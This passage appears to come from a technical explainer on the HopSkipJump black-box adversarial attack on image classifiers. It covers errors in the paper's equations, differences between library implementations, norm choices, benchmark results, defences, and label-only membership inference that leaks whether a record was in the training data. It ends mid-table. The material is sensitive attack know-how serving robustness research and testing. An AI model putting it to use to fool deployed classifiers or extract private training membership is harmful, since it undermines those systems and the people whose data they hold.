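Several slips in the paper can break an implementation that follows it literally. The worst concerns the mixing weight α. In equation 6 of Chen and colleagues, α multiplies the original image, so α = 1 gives the cat photograph, but Algorithm 1 works only if α = 1 gives the current image. Coding both as printed makes the binary search run the wrong way. If the halfway blend is labeled "fish", the search converges to the current image and returns it almost unchanged. If the blend is labeled "cat", the search converges to the original photograph, which is not adversarial. MindSpore's code uses the direction that Algorithm 1 needs.

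Section IV-D swaps the two starting rules, prescribing an image of the target class for untargeted attacks and blended noise for targeted ones. The experimental section states them correctly. The mistake is mostly harmless for an untargeted run, since a photograph of another class also has a wrong label. But a targeted run may never begin if it relies on noise, because there is little reason to expect noise to get one chosen label out of 1,000.

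The halving loop in Algorithm 2 also contains two errors. It continues while φ = 0, but the paper defines φ as +1 or −1, so a literal version would never halve a failed step. The loop also tests a step length called ε but halves one called ξ. The 0 is probably left over from the original code, since implementations of the attack commonly represent failure as 0 and convert it to −1 only when averaging the probes. The formula for the ℓ∞ return mistakenly swaps x and x* in two places.

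### How the code differs from the paper

Foolbox and MindSpore both use the published thresholds by default, multiplied by an adjustable factor, gamma, that is set to 1. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, a version for tabular data instead of images, uses 0.01/√d for ℓ2 and 0.01/d for ℓ∞. Its ℓ2 probes are therefore 1% of the distance long, instead of the published 1/d of it. On an input the size of an ImageNet picture, this would make the probes about 1,500 times longer and cut the binary search from 26 queries to 16. For a table with fewer than 100 columns, Holistic AI's threshold is stricter than the published one.

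This difference probably has little effect on accuracy, because the ratio of probe length to search error stays the same. But two programs named HopSkipJump can send quite different queries.

Comments in Holistic AI's code identify two places where it follows the authors' own program instead of the paper:

- In the first iteration, the probes have a length of 0.1 times the pixel range. For an ImageNet picture 40 away from the original, that is nearly 400 times what equation 15 gives.
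- If all probes return the same answer, which would make the estimate zero, the code drops the baseline and averages the random directions, with a minus sign if every answer was "not fish". The attack therefore takes a nearly random step instead of stopping with an error.

Libraries also differ in which image they return. HEART (2024) extends the HopSkipJump code of ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and its loop ends just after a step away from the boundary, without the final binary search of Algorithm 2. Holistic AI's loop does the same. Without that search, three iterations in the two-dimensional example would return an image at a distance of 1.66 instead of 1.03. The difference is smaller in long runs because the steps shrink. After 50 iterations, the returned image is at most 14% farther from the original image than the last boundary point is, and only about 1% farther if the step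 was almost entirely sideways, as it usually is on ImageNet. After five iterations, these figures are 45% and 10%. Anyone who uses such code to compare attacks at small budgets should add the missing search.

The name max_num_evals suggests a total query budget, but the setting limits only the probes in one iteration. Chen and colleagues point this out in their code's README, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, and tell users who compare attacks to add their own counter. Because iteration t uses 100√t probes, the limit has no effect in a default run of any of these libraries, and the number of iterations determines the total.

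| Library | Default iterations | Limit on probes per iteration | Probes in a full run (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox, older version | 64 | 10,000 | 34,500 |
| HEART | 50 | 10,000 | 23,900 |
| Holistic AI | 50 | 10,000 | 23,900 |
| MindSpore | 20 | 1,000 | 6,200 |

The description at the top of MindSpore's code gives the default as 64 iterations, but the program runs 20 by default. A user who relies on the description would think the attack made more than five times as many queries as it did.

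A user reported on GitHub that the attack in Foolbox's second version always minimised ℓ2, even when ℓ∞ was selected. According to the reply, a line of code read the default distance instead of the chosen one. Any ℓ∞ results from the affected code therefore come from an attack that was minimising ℓ2.

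## Why the attack minimises a norm, and how ℓ2 and ℓ∞ differ

The choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ matters because the distance to the original is the quantity that HopSkipJump minimises. For a chosen p, Chen and colleagues state the problem as

minimise ‖x − x*‖p subject to φ(x) = +1

where every value of x must lie between 0 and 1. Without the distance, any photograph of a fish would solve the problem. The attacker needs an image in which a person still sees the cat, but has no formula for what people see. Closeness in pixel values is the substitute. It is a rough one, since, as Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out, a slight shift of a picture can produce a large distance although people hardly notice it.

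### The norm as objective and the norm as budget

Many other attacks exchange the two roles. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, sets out both problems:

| Type of attack | Minimises | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm | the size of the change | the label is wrong |
| Fixed-budget | a loss that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label | the size of the change is at most ε |

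Square Attack, a score-based method, is a fixed-budget attack. *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 attacks by Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), describes it as adding coloured squares to the image and keeping each one that increases the model's error. In the ℓ∞ version, every value it modifies ends up exactly ε away from the original, since a smaller change would bring no benefit.

HopSkipJump is a minimum-norm attack, so saying that it works under a "p-norm constraint" is imprecise, although Chen and colleagues list "constraint ℓp" among the inputs in their pseudocode. The algorithm sets no maximum distance ε. It returns its last image however far that image still is from the original cat image, and guarantees only the label.

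The minimum-norm form suits an attacker who sees only labels. The model still returns "cat" after nearly any small change to the cat photograph, so a fixed-budget attack has no loss to lower. A minimum-norm attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies, and can compute its objective, the size of the change, exactly at any time. The fixed-budget form is easier for attackers with gradients. *AttackBench* describes the minimum-norm problem as more complex because the attack must both find a valid adversarial example and make the change as small as possible. Gradient descent also cannot solve this problem directly, since the label condition is not differentiable.

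A fixed-budget attack pushes the input as far into the wrong region as ε allows, whereas HopSkipJump's output sits just across the boundary, where the fish score barely exceeds the next highest.

### Reading a success rate off the distances

The success rate at a threshold ε is the share of images for which the attack got to within ε of the original. Equation 17 of Chen and colleagues' paper turns this into the classifier's accuracy under attack:

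accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − success rate)

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of test images correctly, and an attack on ten of the correctly labelled images returns the distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.5. At a distance limit of ε = 0.5, the success rate is 30% and the accuracy under attack is 63%. At ε = 1, the success rate is 60% and the accuracy is 36%. The same ten runs give both results, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, prefer minimum-norm attacks for testing classifiers for this reason.

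The curves of two classifiers' accuracy against ε can cross, with one resisting small changes better and the other larger ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that this happens often. When they moved ε away from the value that a standard benchmark uses, 17 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet classifiers shifted by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. A HopSkipJump success rate also depends on the query budget, so it means little unless the paper gives both ε and the budget.

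### What a norm is good for

Chen and colleagues adopt norms as the standard choices without arguing for them, but the algorithm would be hard to run with most other measures of similarity.

The attacker has both images, so it can compute the norm of their difference without querying the model. A norm also gives a projection, a formula for the image closest to the current one within a given distance of x*. As that distance shrinks to zero, the projection traces the path from the current image to x* that the binary search needs. The proof of Theorem 1 also depends on the norm, because it tracks the squared ℓ2 distance from one iteration to the next.

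The last advantage of minimising a norm is that it makes attacks easier to compare. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the model's gradients, reaches an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 when it aims at a chosen label. Chen and colleagues could report that targeted HopSkipJump reaches a comparable distance in 5,000 to 10,000 queries because both attacks minimise the same quantity. All these advantages are conveniences for people who run and study attacks, not evidence that a perturbation with a small norm looks small.

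### Shrinking for ℓ2, clipping for ℓ∞

Both versions run the same loop, with these differences:

| | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Step away from the boundary | ξ along v, scaled to length 1 | ξ up or down in every channel, by the sign of v |
| Return to the boundary | blend with the original | clip each channel |
| Search threshold θ | 1/d^1.5 | 1/d² |
| Probe length δ | ℓ2 distance / d | ℓ∞ distance / d |

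Write y for the image after the step. The ℓ2 version returns along a straight line:

x = (1 − α) x* + α y

The ℓ∞ version sets a limit a = α × ‖y − x*‖∞ and brings every value that differs from the original by more than a back to the limit:

xᵢ = max( min( yᵢ, x*ᵢ + a ), x*ᵢ − a )

Suppose two values are both 0.40 in the cat photograph, but 0.70 and 0.45 in y. A limit of 0.10 lowers the 0.70 to 0.50 and leaves the 0.45 unchanged. Blending would shrink both differences by the same factor.

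With the same limit, the formula in Chen and colleagues' paper reduces to the larger of x*ᵢ and yᵢ − a. It never makes a value darker than in the original, and it gives the cat photograph at α = 1 instead of α = 0. Holistic AI's code has the correct clip.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the original is at (0, 0), the classifier returns "fish" when the first coordinate is above 1, and the attack starts at (1, 3). The ℓ∞ distance there is 3. The gradient (1, 0) has the signs (1, 0), so a first step of size 3 leads to (4, 3). Clipping both coordinates to 1 gives (1, 1), at ℓ∞ distance 1, and no "fish" point is closer by this measure. The gradient step is unnecessary in this example, because clipping (1, 3) directly would also give (1, 1).

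The ℓ2 version was at (1, 0.72) after one iteration and kept moving towards (1, 0). Further iterations don't reduce the ℓ∞ version's distance, because ℓ∞ counts only the largest change, and so every boundary point whose second coordinate lies between −1 and 1 is equally far away. By Euclidean distance, the ℓ∞ version's result of (1, 1) is worse, at 1.41 against 1.23 for (1, 0.72).

On a real image nearly every channel affects the score, so the smallest change has a different shape under each norm. Suppose S has to rise by 10 and its gradient is (3, 4). The smallest change by ℓ2 is (1.2, 1.6), which is proportional to the gradient and has length 2. The smallest by ℓ∞ is about (1.43, 1.43), which changes both channels equally. For a flat boundary, the ℓ2 distance is the required rise divided by the Euclidean length of the gradient, and the ℓ∞ distance is the rise divided by the sum of the gradient's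 absolute values. Pintor and colleagues use this rule to estimate the distance to the boundary.

#### The sign step

Chen and colleagues take signs because this converges faster in practice, as in earlier gradient-based attacks. A rough calculation for ImageNet shows why it should. With 100 probes, the estimate v is mostly random noise, and its largest entry is about 4.6 times its typical one. If the attacker scaled v so that this entry changed its channel by ξ, most other channels would change far less, whereas the sign step changes them all by ξ. Taking signs lowers the cosine with the true gradient from about 0.02 to 0.016, but it makes the step 4.6 times as long in Euclidean length. S therefore rises almost four times as much for the same maximum change to any channel.

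#### The search thresholds

The formula θ = 1/d^(q+1), with q = 1 − 1/p, gives both thresholds. The ℓ∞ search has to be finer by a factor of √d because it can be off by θ times the distance in all d channels at once, and the Euclidean length of that error is √d times θ times the distance. The probes have Euclidean length δ in both versions. With the finer threshold, the largest offset equals a probe's typical movement along the gradient, as it does in the ℓ2 version.

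On large images this makes the ℓ∞ probes too small for single-precision arithmetic. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 on ImageNet, a probe typically changes a pixel value by about 10⁻⁹, far below the spacing of most single-precision pixel values, so most of the probe is lost to rounding. Holistic AI's looser threshold avoids the problem because it lengthens the ℓ∞ probes by the same factor as the ℓ2 ones.

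### Why there is no ℓ0 version

The ℓ0 distance counts how many values differ from the original, no matter by how much. Chen and colleagues list it among the standard choices but develop the attack only for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and Holistic AI's code accepts only those two. Chen and colleagues don't explain why they leave ℓ0 out, but the attack's loop does not fit it.

Blending shrinks every change but undoes none, so the number of changed values stays the same until α reaches zero. Clipping has the same problem. A suitable projection, which Pintor and colleagues use in their gradient-based attack, keeps the largest changes and resets the others. But the count can only change in whole steps, and resetting one more value can carry the image across the boundary in one jump, so a search over the count would usually stop much too far from the boundary for the tiny probes to work. The attacker would also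 have to know which few channels matter most, and an estimate with a cosine of 0.02 is too noisy to identify them.

Attacks that minimise ℓ0 search differently. The Pointwise attack in Foolbox starts from an image with the wanted label and runs a separate binary search for each value. For the cat photograph, even one query per value would take 150,528 queries. Mahmood and Rathbun's survey classes CornerSearch, another ℓ0 attack, as "non-traditional", along with attacks that recolour an image or paste a patch over it.

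### Distances in grey levels

An ℓ∞ distance converts easily: multiplied by 255, it is the largest change in grey levels. For ℓ2, Chen and colleagues spread the change evenly over the image:

average change in grey levels = ℓ2 distance × 255 / √d

They round the result up and call the unit "bits", although it is grey levels. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is 0.66 grey levels on ImageNet and 4.6 on CIFAR-10, so the same ℓ2 distance is a change seven times as strong on the smaller images. The starting distance of 40 in the earlier examples is about 26 grey levels on ImageNet.

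Strictly, this is a root-mean-square change, which equals the ordinary average only when every value changes by the same amount and is otherwise higher. It also does not show where the change is. Turning a single black pixel white and changing every value in the cat photograph by 1.1 grey levels both give an ℓ2 distance of 1.73.

### The distance as a measurement

The returned distance also measures the classifier's robustness at x*. It is an upper bound on the true distance from x* to the boundary, because the attack has found an image at that distance with a wanted label, and a closer one may exist. Accuracy under attack, calculated from such distances, therefore tends to overstate a classifier's robustness.

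Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, measured how loose this bound can be. For 200 images, Xu compared untargeted HopSkipJump with a version that runs a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeps the shortest distance. The untargeted attack came within 10% of the best known distance for 107 images. It fell short on the rest mostly because of the random starting image, which decides the final class. In ten repeated runs on CIFAR-10, the distance was unstable for only one of the 93 images that always ended in the same class, compared with 63 of the 107 whose final class varied.

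Trying every class takes nine times as many queries on CIFAR-10 and 99 times as many on CIFAR-100. Xu's variant uses fewer queries by starting with all classes and regularly dropping those with the longest distances. It reached the 10% range for 199 of the 200 images. The best known distances are upper bounds, so the true gap may be larger.

#### Guessing what was in the training set

Membership inference is a privacy attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a model was trained on cancer patients, membership reveals that the person had cancer. Earlier methods looked for unusually high confidence scores, because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) replaced the score with a distance. They ran HopSkipJump on an image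 and guessed "member" if the ℓ2 distance was above a threshold tuned on their own model. They assigned misclassified images a distance of zero.

For a linear classifier with two classes (logistic regression), replacing the confidence score with the distance to the boundary loses no information. The distance is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖, where w and b are the learned weights and offset, and the confidence score depends on the same w · x + b. Choquette-Choo and colleagues conjectured that the relationship would also hold for deep networks, and their results support this. The table shows the share of correct guesses when half the images were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

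| Method | CIFAR-100 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "member" if the label is correct | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Confidence scores | 88.1% | 55.7% |
| HopSkipJump distance | 88.0% | 57.8% |

On CIFAR-10, about 2,500 queries per image, costing roughly $0.25 at one company's prices, were enough to match an attack with full access to the model. With fewer than 300 queries, adding random noise and counting how often the label stayed the same worked better. Defences that disguise the confidence scores made no difference because they don't change the labels. Only training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example, or with a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced the leak. Both lowered the model's accuracy.

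The first row of the table accounts for most of the success on CIFAR-100. These networks had memorised small training sets, so a wrong label was a strong sign of a non-member. Xu removed the misclassified images and tested six models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the HopSkipJump distance identified 0.2% to 2.8% of members, where random guessing would identify 1%. Some images are easy to classify and lie far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on them. Xu corrected for this by subtracting the average distance of copies shifted by one pixel. Together with the search over classes, this raised the share of members identified on CIFAR-10 from 0.8% to 4.0%.

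Later work reports the same weakness. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only methods typically need many queries and find few members when false alarms must be rare. *XposedMIA* (2026) reports that non-members sometimes have larger distances than members, so its attack first uses examples whose membership is known to decide which side of the threshold indicates a member.

A distance larger than the minimum can still be useful here, as long as the attacker measures it the same way for every image. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses a label-only baseline that moves each input towards a fixed reference point and records where the label changes, which takes fewer queries than searching for the nearest boundary point. The baseline then compares this distance with distances measured the same way on reference models.

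## What the original experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump in 2019 on four image collections, with networks whose accuracy was close to the best of the time.

| Collection | Image size | Classes | Images attacked | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 1,000 | small convolutional network |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 20-layer ResNet, 121-layer DenseNet |
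| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 20-layer ResNet, 121-layer DenseNet |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 × 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 50-layer ResNet |

The experiments used only images that the network classified correctly, and each run stopped at 25,000 queries. Google's Cloud Vision service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 25,000 queries would take about 14 minutes, and the 1.2 million queries of a full Boundary Attack run would take 11 hours. The ImageNet results are the least certain because the images came from only ten of the 1,000 classes.

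The experiments compared HopSkipJump mainly with Boundary Attack and Opt Attack, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. They included Limited Attack, the label-only method of Ilyas and colleagues, only in the targeted ℓ∞ runs. In targeted runs, every attack had the same target class and starting photograph, so none had the advantage of a better starting point.

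The main metric is the median distance between the adversarial image and the original after a given number of queries. The attack gets at least this close on half of the images, but the median doesn't show how badly it does on the worst ones.

### Distances for a given number of queries

These are the median ℓ2 distances for the two ResNets:

| Setting | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
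|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | Opt Attack | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | Opt Attack | 8.21 | 4.76 | 1.06 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Opt Attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
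| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Opt Attack | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump had the lowest median distance in all 24 settings that Chen and colleagues tabulate, at all three query budgets. In each of the four settings above, its median was lower with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack's was with 20,000. Its lead depended heavily on the budget. In untargeted runs on CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack's median was 5 times as large as HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries, 11 times as large at 5,000 and twice as large at 20,000. In untargeted runs on MNIST, the medians at 20,000 queries were almost equal, at 1.48 for HopSkipJump and 1.50 for Boundary Attack.

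HopSkipJump's lead over Boundary Attack looks even larger in ℓ∞ distance. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump kept every pixel within 8 grey levels of the original for about 70% of CIFAR-10 images, while Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same. Part of this lead comes from the choice of distance, because Boundary Attack was designed to minimise ℓ2 rather than ℓ∞.

The distance depended far more on the dataset than on the type of network. On CIFAR-10, the median distances for untargeted attacks at 20,000 queries were 0.13 for the ResNet and 0.12 for the much deeper DenseNet. On MNIST, the median was 1.48, or about 13 grey levels per pixel, compared with 0.6 grey levels on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues suggest that networks are harder to fool on simpler tasks.

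### Why a chosen label takes more queries

At 5,000 queries on ImageNet, the median distance for targeted attacks is 17 times that for untargeted attacks. Part of this gap is unavoidable. Any image that succeeds in a targeted attack would also succeed in an untargeted one, so the closest targeted example can't be closer than the closest untargeted example. An untargeted attack on the cat photograph can end in any of 999 wrong classes, while Chen and colleagues drew each target class at random, regardless of how much it resembled the original.

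The rest comes from the starting image. The targeted attack starts from an unrelated photograph, which is farther from the original than a noisy copy of it and may lead to a poor local minimum. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the targeted attack's median distance is still 72, or about 47 grey levels.

On CIFAR-10, the median distance for targeted attacks is 4.5 times that for untargeted attacks at 1,000 queries and 1.6 times at 20,000. This suggests that most of the early gap was distance the attack had not yet removed. On ImageNet, the ratio is still 13 at 20,000 queries. Because those runs had not converged, the results don't show how much of the gap more queries would remove and how much exists because targeted examples lie farther from the original image.

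### ImageNet runs do not converge

Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet even after 25,000 queries. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, the median distance in untargeted attacks fell by 11% on MNIST, 38% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on ImageNet. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, it fell by 72%.

"HopSkipJumpAttack: A Query-Efficient Decision-Based Attack" conjectures that the number of queries needed depends on the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary. The formula for the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients supports the part about dimension, giving 0.27 on MNIST but only 0.02 on ImageNet with 100 probes. The number of iterations hardly depends on image size, so the attack makes about as many corrections on ImageNet as on MNIST, but in much less accurate directions.

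### Comparison with attacks that use gradients

Chen and colleagues also give results for two white-box attacks, Carlini and Wagner's (C&W) for ℓ2 and the basic iterative method (BIM) for ℓ∞. Both were targeted. BIM takes repeated small steps along the signs of the true gradient. The HopSkipJump figures below are medians for the ResNets at 20,000 queries.

| Collection and distance | White-box attack, average | HopSkipJump, targeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted |
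|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | C&W: 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | BIM: 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | C&W: 0.96 | 10.95 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | BIM: 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.007 |

On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump matches both attacks. On ImageNet, only untargeted HopSkipJump matches them, after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, and its task is easier than theirs because they are targeted. When all three attacks are targeted, HopSkipJump's distances on ImageNet are still about ten times as large as theirs.

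The table also compares medians for HopSkipJump with averages for the other attacks. A few images that need large changes raise an average much more than a median, so the comparison somewhat favors HopSkipJump. It still shows that on small images, in 2019, an attacker who saw only labels could use several thousand queries to get about as close to the original image as an attacker who had the whole model.

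### Defences that hide the gradient

For the tests of defences, Chen and colleagues used MNIST, where defences such as adversarial training worked best. They chose three:

- Defensive distillation makes the gradient vanish, as described earlier.
- Region-based classification labels many random points around the input and returns the majority label, so the gradient at the input itself is a poor guide.
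- For adversarial training, they attacked a public model that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples.

An appendix adds a model with no gradient. The model turns each pixel into 0 or 1, depending on whether it is above a threshold, and passes the result to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. Chen and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, which gave 96% and 94.5% accuracy on unaltered images.

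| Defence | Distance limit | Queries | HopSkipJump's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1,000 | 86% |
| | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 50,000 | 99% |
| | ℓ2 3.0 | 2,000 | 91% |
| Region-based classification | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 2,000 | 82% |
| | ℓ2 3.0 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Random forest, threshold 0.1 | ℓ2 3.0 | 1,000 | about 96% |
| Random forest, threshold 0.5 | ℓ2 3.0 | 3,000 | about 50% |
| | ℓ2 3.0 | 25,000 | 99% |
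| Adversarial training | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 50,000 | 11.0% |

An ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 lets each pixel change by up to 76 grey levels, a large change, but people can still read the digit. Against the distilled network, HopSkipJump did about as well as C&W once it had 10,000 to 50,000 queries. Against region-based classification, it matched a white-box attack built for defences of that kind, although Chen and colleagues had to loosen the binary search because the random votes blur the boundary.

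Adversarial training is the only defence in the table that withstood the attacks. HopSkipJump's success rate of 11.0% was still higher than the 7.4% that BIM reached with full access to the gradient. White-box attacks can do better than BIM did, though. HopSkipJump left the network with an accuracy of 87.58%, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to the best white-box results on the same model.

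The 11% differs from the other rows because each defence changes something different. Distillation removes the slope but leaves the boundary close to the original images, where HopSkipJump can still find it. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther away, which makes every kind of attack harder.

The random forest is the clearest case. Its score is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a pixel crosses the threshold, so S has no useful gradient. The boundary still has a direction, because it consists of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one pixel's axis. Close to such a piece, a probe's label depends on which way it moves that pixel, so averaging the probes recovers the direction, as it does for a smooth boundary. Boundary Attack also works without a gradient, but at the threshold of 0.5 it only reached a median of 5 after 25,000 queries.

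*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists hidden gradients among the standard pitfalls in testing defences, because they make a defence look secure when it often fails against gradient-free attacks. Chen and colleagues proposed HopSkipJump as a first test for any new defence for this reason. Their evidence comes from small images of digits, and the three models that failed were weak by later standards.

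### Checks by other researchers

In 2021, Mahmood and Rathbun collected published results for HopSkipJump but did not rerun the attack. Most of these results come from papers that present a rival attack, so the researchers had little reason to tune HopSkipJump well.

| Setting | Distance limit | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 162 on average | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 1,022 on average | 99.7% |
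| ImageNet, ResNet-50, untargeted | ℓ∞ 0.05 | 750 on average | 19.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, targeted | mean squared error 0.001 | 17,000 | 80% |

The CIFAR-10 row fits the original results, and so does the last row once its distance measure is corrected. Mahmood and Rathbun give that row's limit as an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, but its source papers measure mean squared error. On ImageNet, a mean squared error of 0.001 is an ℓ2 distance of about 12, which is in the same range as Chen and colleagues' median of 10.95 at 20,000 queries.

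The 19.9% success rate on ImageNet, reported in the paper that introduced the later RayS attack, is lower than the original experiments would suggest. RayS reached 99.8% in the same test. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the median ℓ∞ distance on the same type of network was 0.057 at 1,000 queries and 0.017 at 5,000, so well over half the images should have come within 0.05. A difference in code or settings could explain the gap. The Foolbox bug that made the attack minimise ℓ2 when the user had selected ℓ∞ would lower the success rate, but there is no evidence that it affected this test.

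Mahmood and Rathbun's more lasting contribution is a warning that success rates depend on which of three conditions a paper imposes: a wrong label, a maximum number of queries and a maximum distance. The reported success rates in their survey include 100% for one attack and 92.2% for another, but only the second attack had to stay within a distance limit. They inaccurately list Chen and colleagues among those who set no distance limit, though that paper also plots success rates against distance at fixed query budgets.

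Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compare attacks more directly in *BlackboxBench*. They rebuilt 29 query-based attacks in one codebase and ran them on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. A newer attack, CISA, was the best label-only method. They also found that ResNet-50 is easier to attack than newer designs such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, which have smoother boundaries. ResNet-50 is the only ImageNet network in the 2019 experiments, so an attacker facing a newer model would probably get larger distances than those reported.

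### HopSkipJump as a test today

Researchers still use HopSkipJump to test defences and to benchmark new attacks. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran it on two kinds of tree-based model, random forests and XGBoost, that detect phishing links and network intrusions. They gave it only 8 iterations of 20 probes, but one of their data sets has just 48 features, and fewer dimensions require fewer probes. By the cosine formula, 20 probes in 48 dimensions give a direction about as accurate as 63,000 probes on ImageNet.

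Their study also includes a modern example of a hidden gradient. ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from small changes in the score, barely reduced XGBoost's accuracy on phishing links, because a tree model's score stays constant under small changes to the input. Averaged over all sizes of change, accuracy was 98% under ZOO but 36% under Square Attack. Testers who can see scores often use Square Attack to check for hidden gradients. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses it to find images that seem robust only because the gradient is unreliable.

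A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of its defence on CIFAR-10 with both HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, giving the results as average ℓ2 distances.

| Network | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 2.08 | 0.88 |
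| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 2.00 | 0.91 |
| Their defence | 3.43 | 3.04 |

In this comparison, the older Boundary Attack found closer adversarial examples than HopSkipJump on every network. Bakiskan and colleagues started Boundary Attack from the nearest image of another class and did not report query counts, so their result does not overturn the 2019 ranking. But HopSkipJump alone would have overestimated the distance to the adversarially trained network's decision boundary by more than a factor of two.

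The attack also looks weak when it is allowed few queries. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) uses HopSkipJump as a baseline with 500 queries per image. For an ImageNet-sized image, that is enough for two full iterations of the default attack, so the result depends mostly on the starting image.

A defence can also pass the test because HopSkipJump stops just across the boundary. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) recover the original label by attacking the adversarial example again until its label changes. This worked for at least 99.1% of HopSkipJump's examples on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but for only 91% to 99% of those from LocalSearch, a score-based attack that ends farther inside the wrong region. An attacker who expected this defence could push the image farther past the boundary, but that would increase its distance from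 the original.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Latent-HSJA, the variant it uses as its label-only baseline. Many of the variant's examples returned to their original class when saved as 8-bit images. Extra queries moved the examples closer to the original images, which made this problem worse and raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 37.9% to 45.2%.

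## Why images from early in a run look wrong to people

Every image that HopSkipJump keeps has the wanted label, but for the first few thousand queries it often doesn't look like a lightly altered version of the original. One cause is that the attack has made only a few corrections, so the image is still far from the original. The other is that pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see, so even after more queries reduce the distance, the change may not look small.

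### The starting photograph shows through

In a targeted run, the first binary search returns a blend of the fish and cat photographs. If the search ends at α = 0.6, each pixel value is 60% fish and 40% cat. A person sees both animals at once, as in the middle of a cross-fade in a film.

An untargeted run blends the cat with noise instead, so its first boundary point looks like a bad, grainy photograph of a cat.

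In the ℓ∞ version, clipping limits how far each value can move towards the fish, which leaves a flat, low-contrast imprint of the fish on the cat.

Later iterations of the ℓ2 version fade the fish but never remove it completely. Each return to the boundary multiplies the whole difference from the cat by α, including whatever is left of the fish. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the image after T iterations is

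x = x* + A (y − x*) + N

Here y is the fish photograph, A is the product of all the mixing weights so far, and N is the sum of the steps away from the boundary, each shrunk by the later returns to the boundary. On ImageNet the steps point in nearly random directions, so N looks like noise. An early targeted image is therefore a cat with a faint fish and some grain on top.

The size of the steps determines how much of the image's remaining difference from the cat is fish and how much is grain. In iteration t, the attack first tries a step whose length is the current distance to the cat divided by √t, nearly at right angles to the line to the cat. This step adds grain, which multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 1/t, and leaves the fish as strong as before. The attack then moves back toward the cat, which shrinks fish and grain equally. The fish's share of the squared distance is therefore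 multiplied by t/(t + 1) in each iteration, and after T iterations it is 1/(T + 1). If the attack has to halve its steps, it adds less grain, and the fish's share is larger.

The table applies this calculation to the median distances that Chen and colleagues measured for targeted ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet. All figures are in grey levels per channel. The total is the square root of the sum of the squares of the fish and grain figures.

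| Queries | Median change | Fish and grain, full steps | Fish and grain, every step halved once |
|---|---|---|---|
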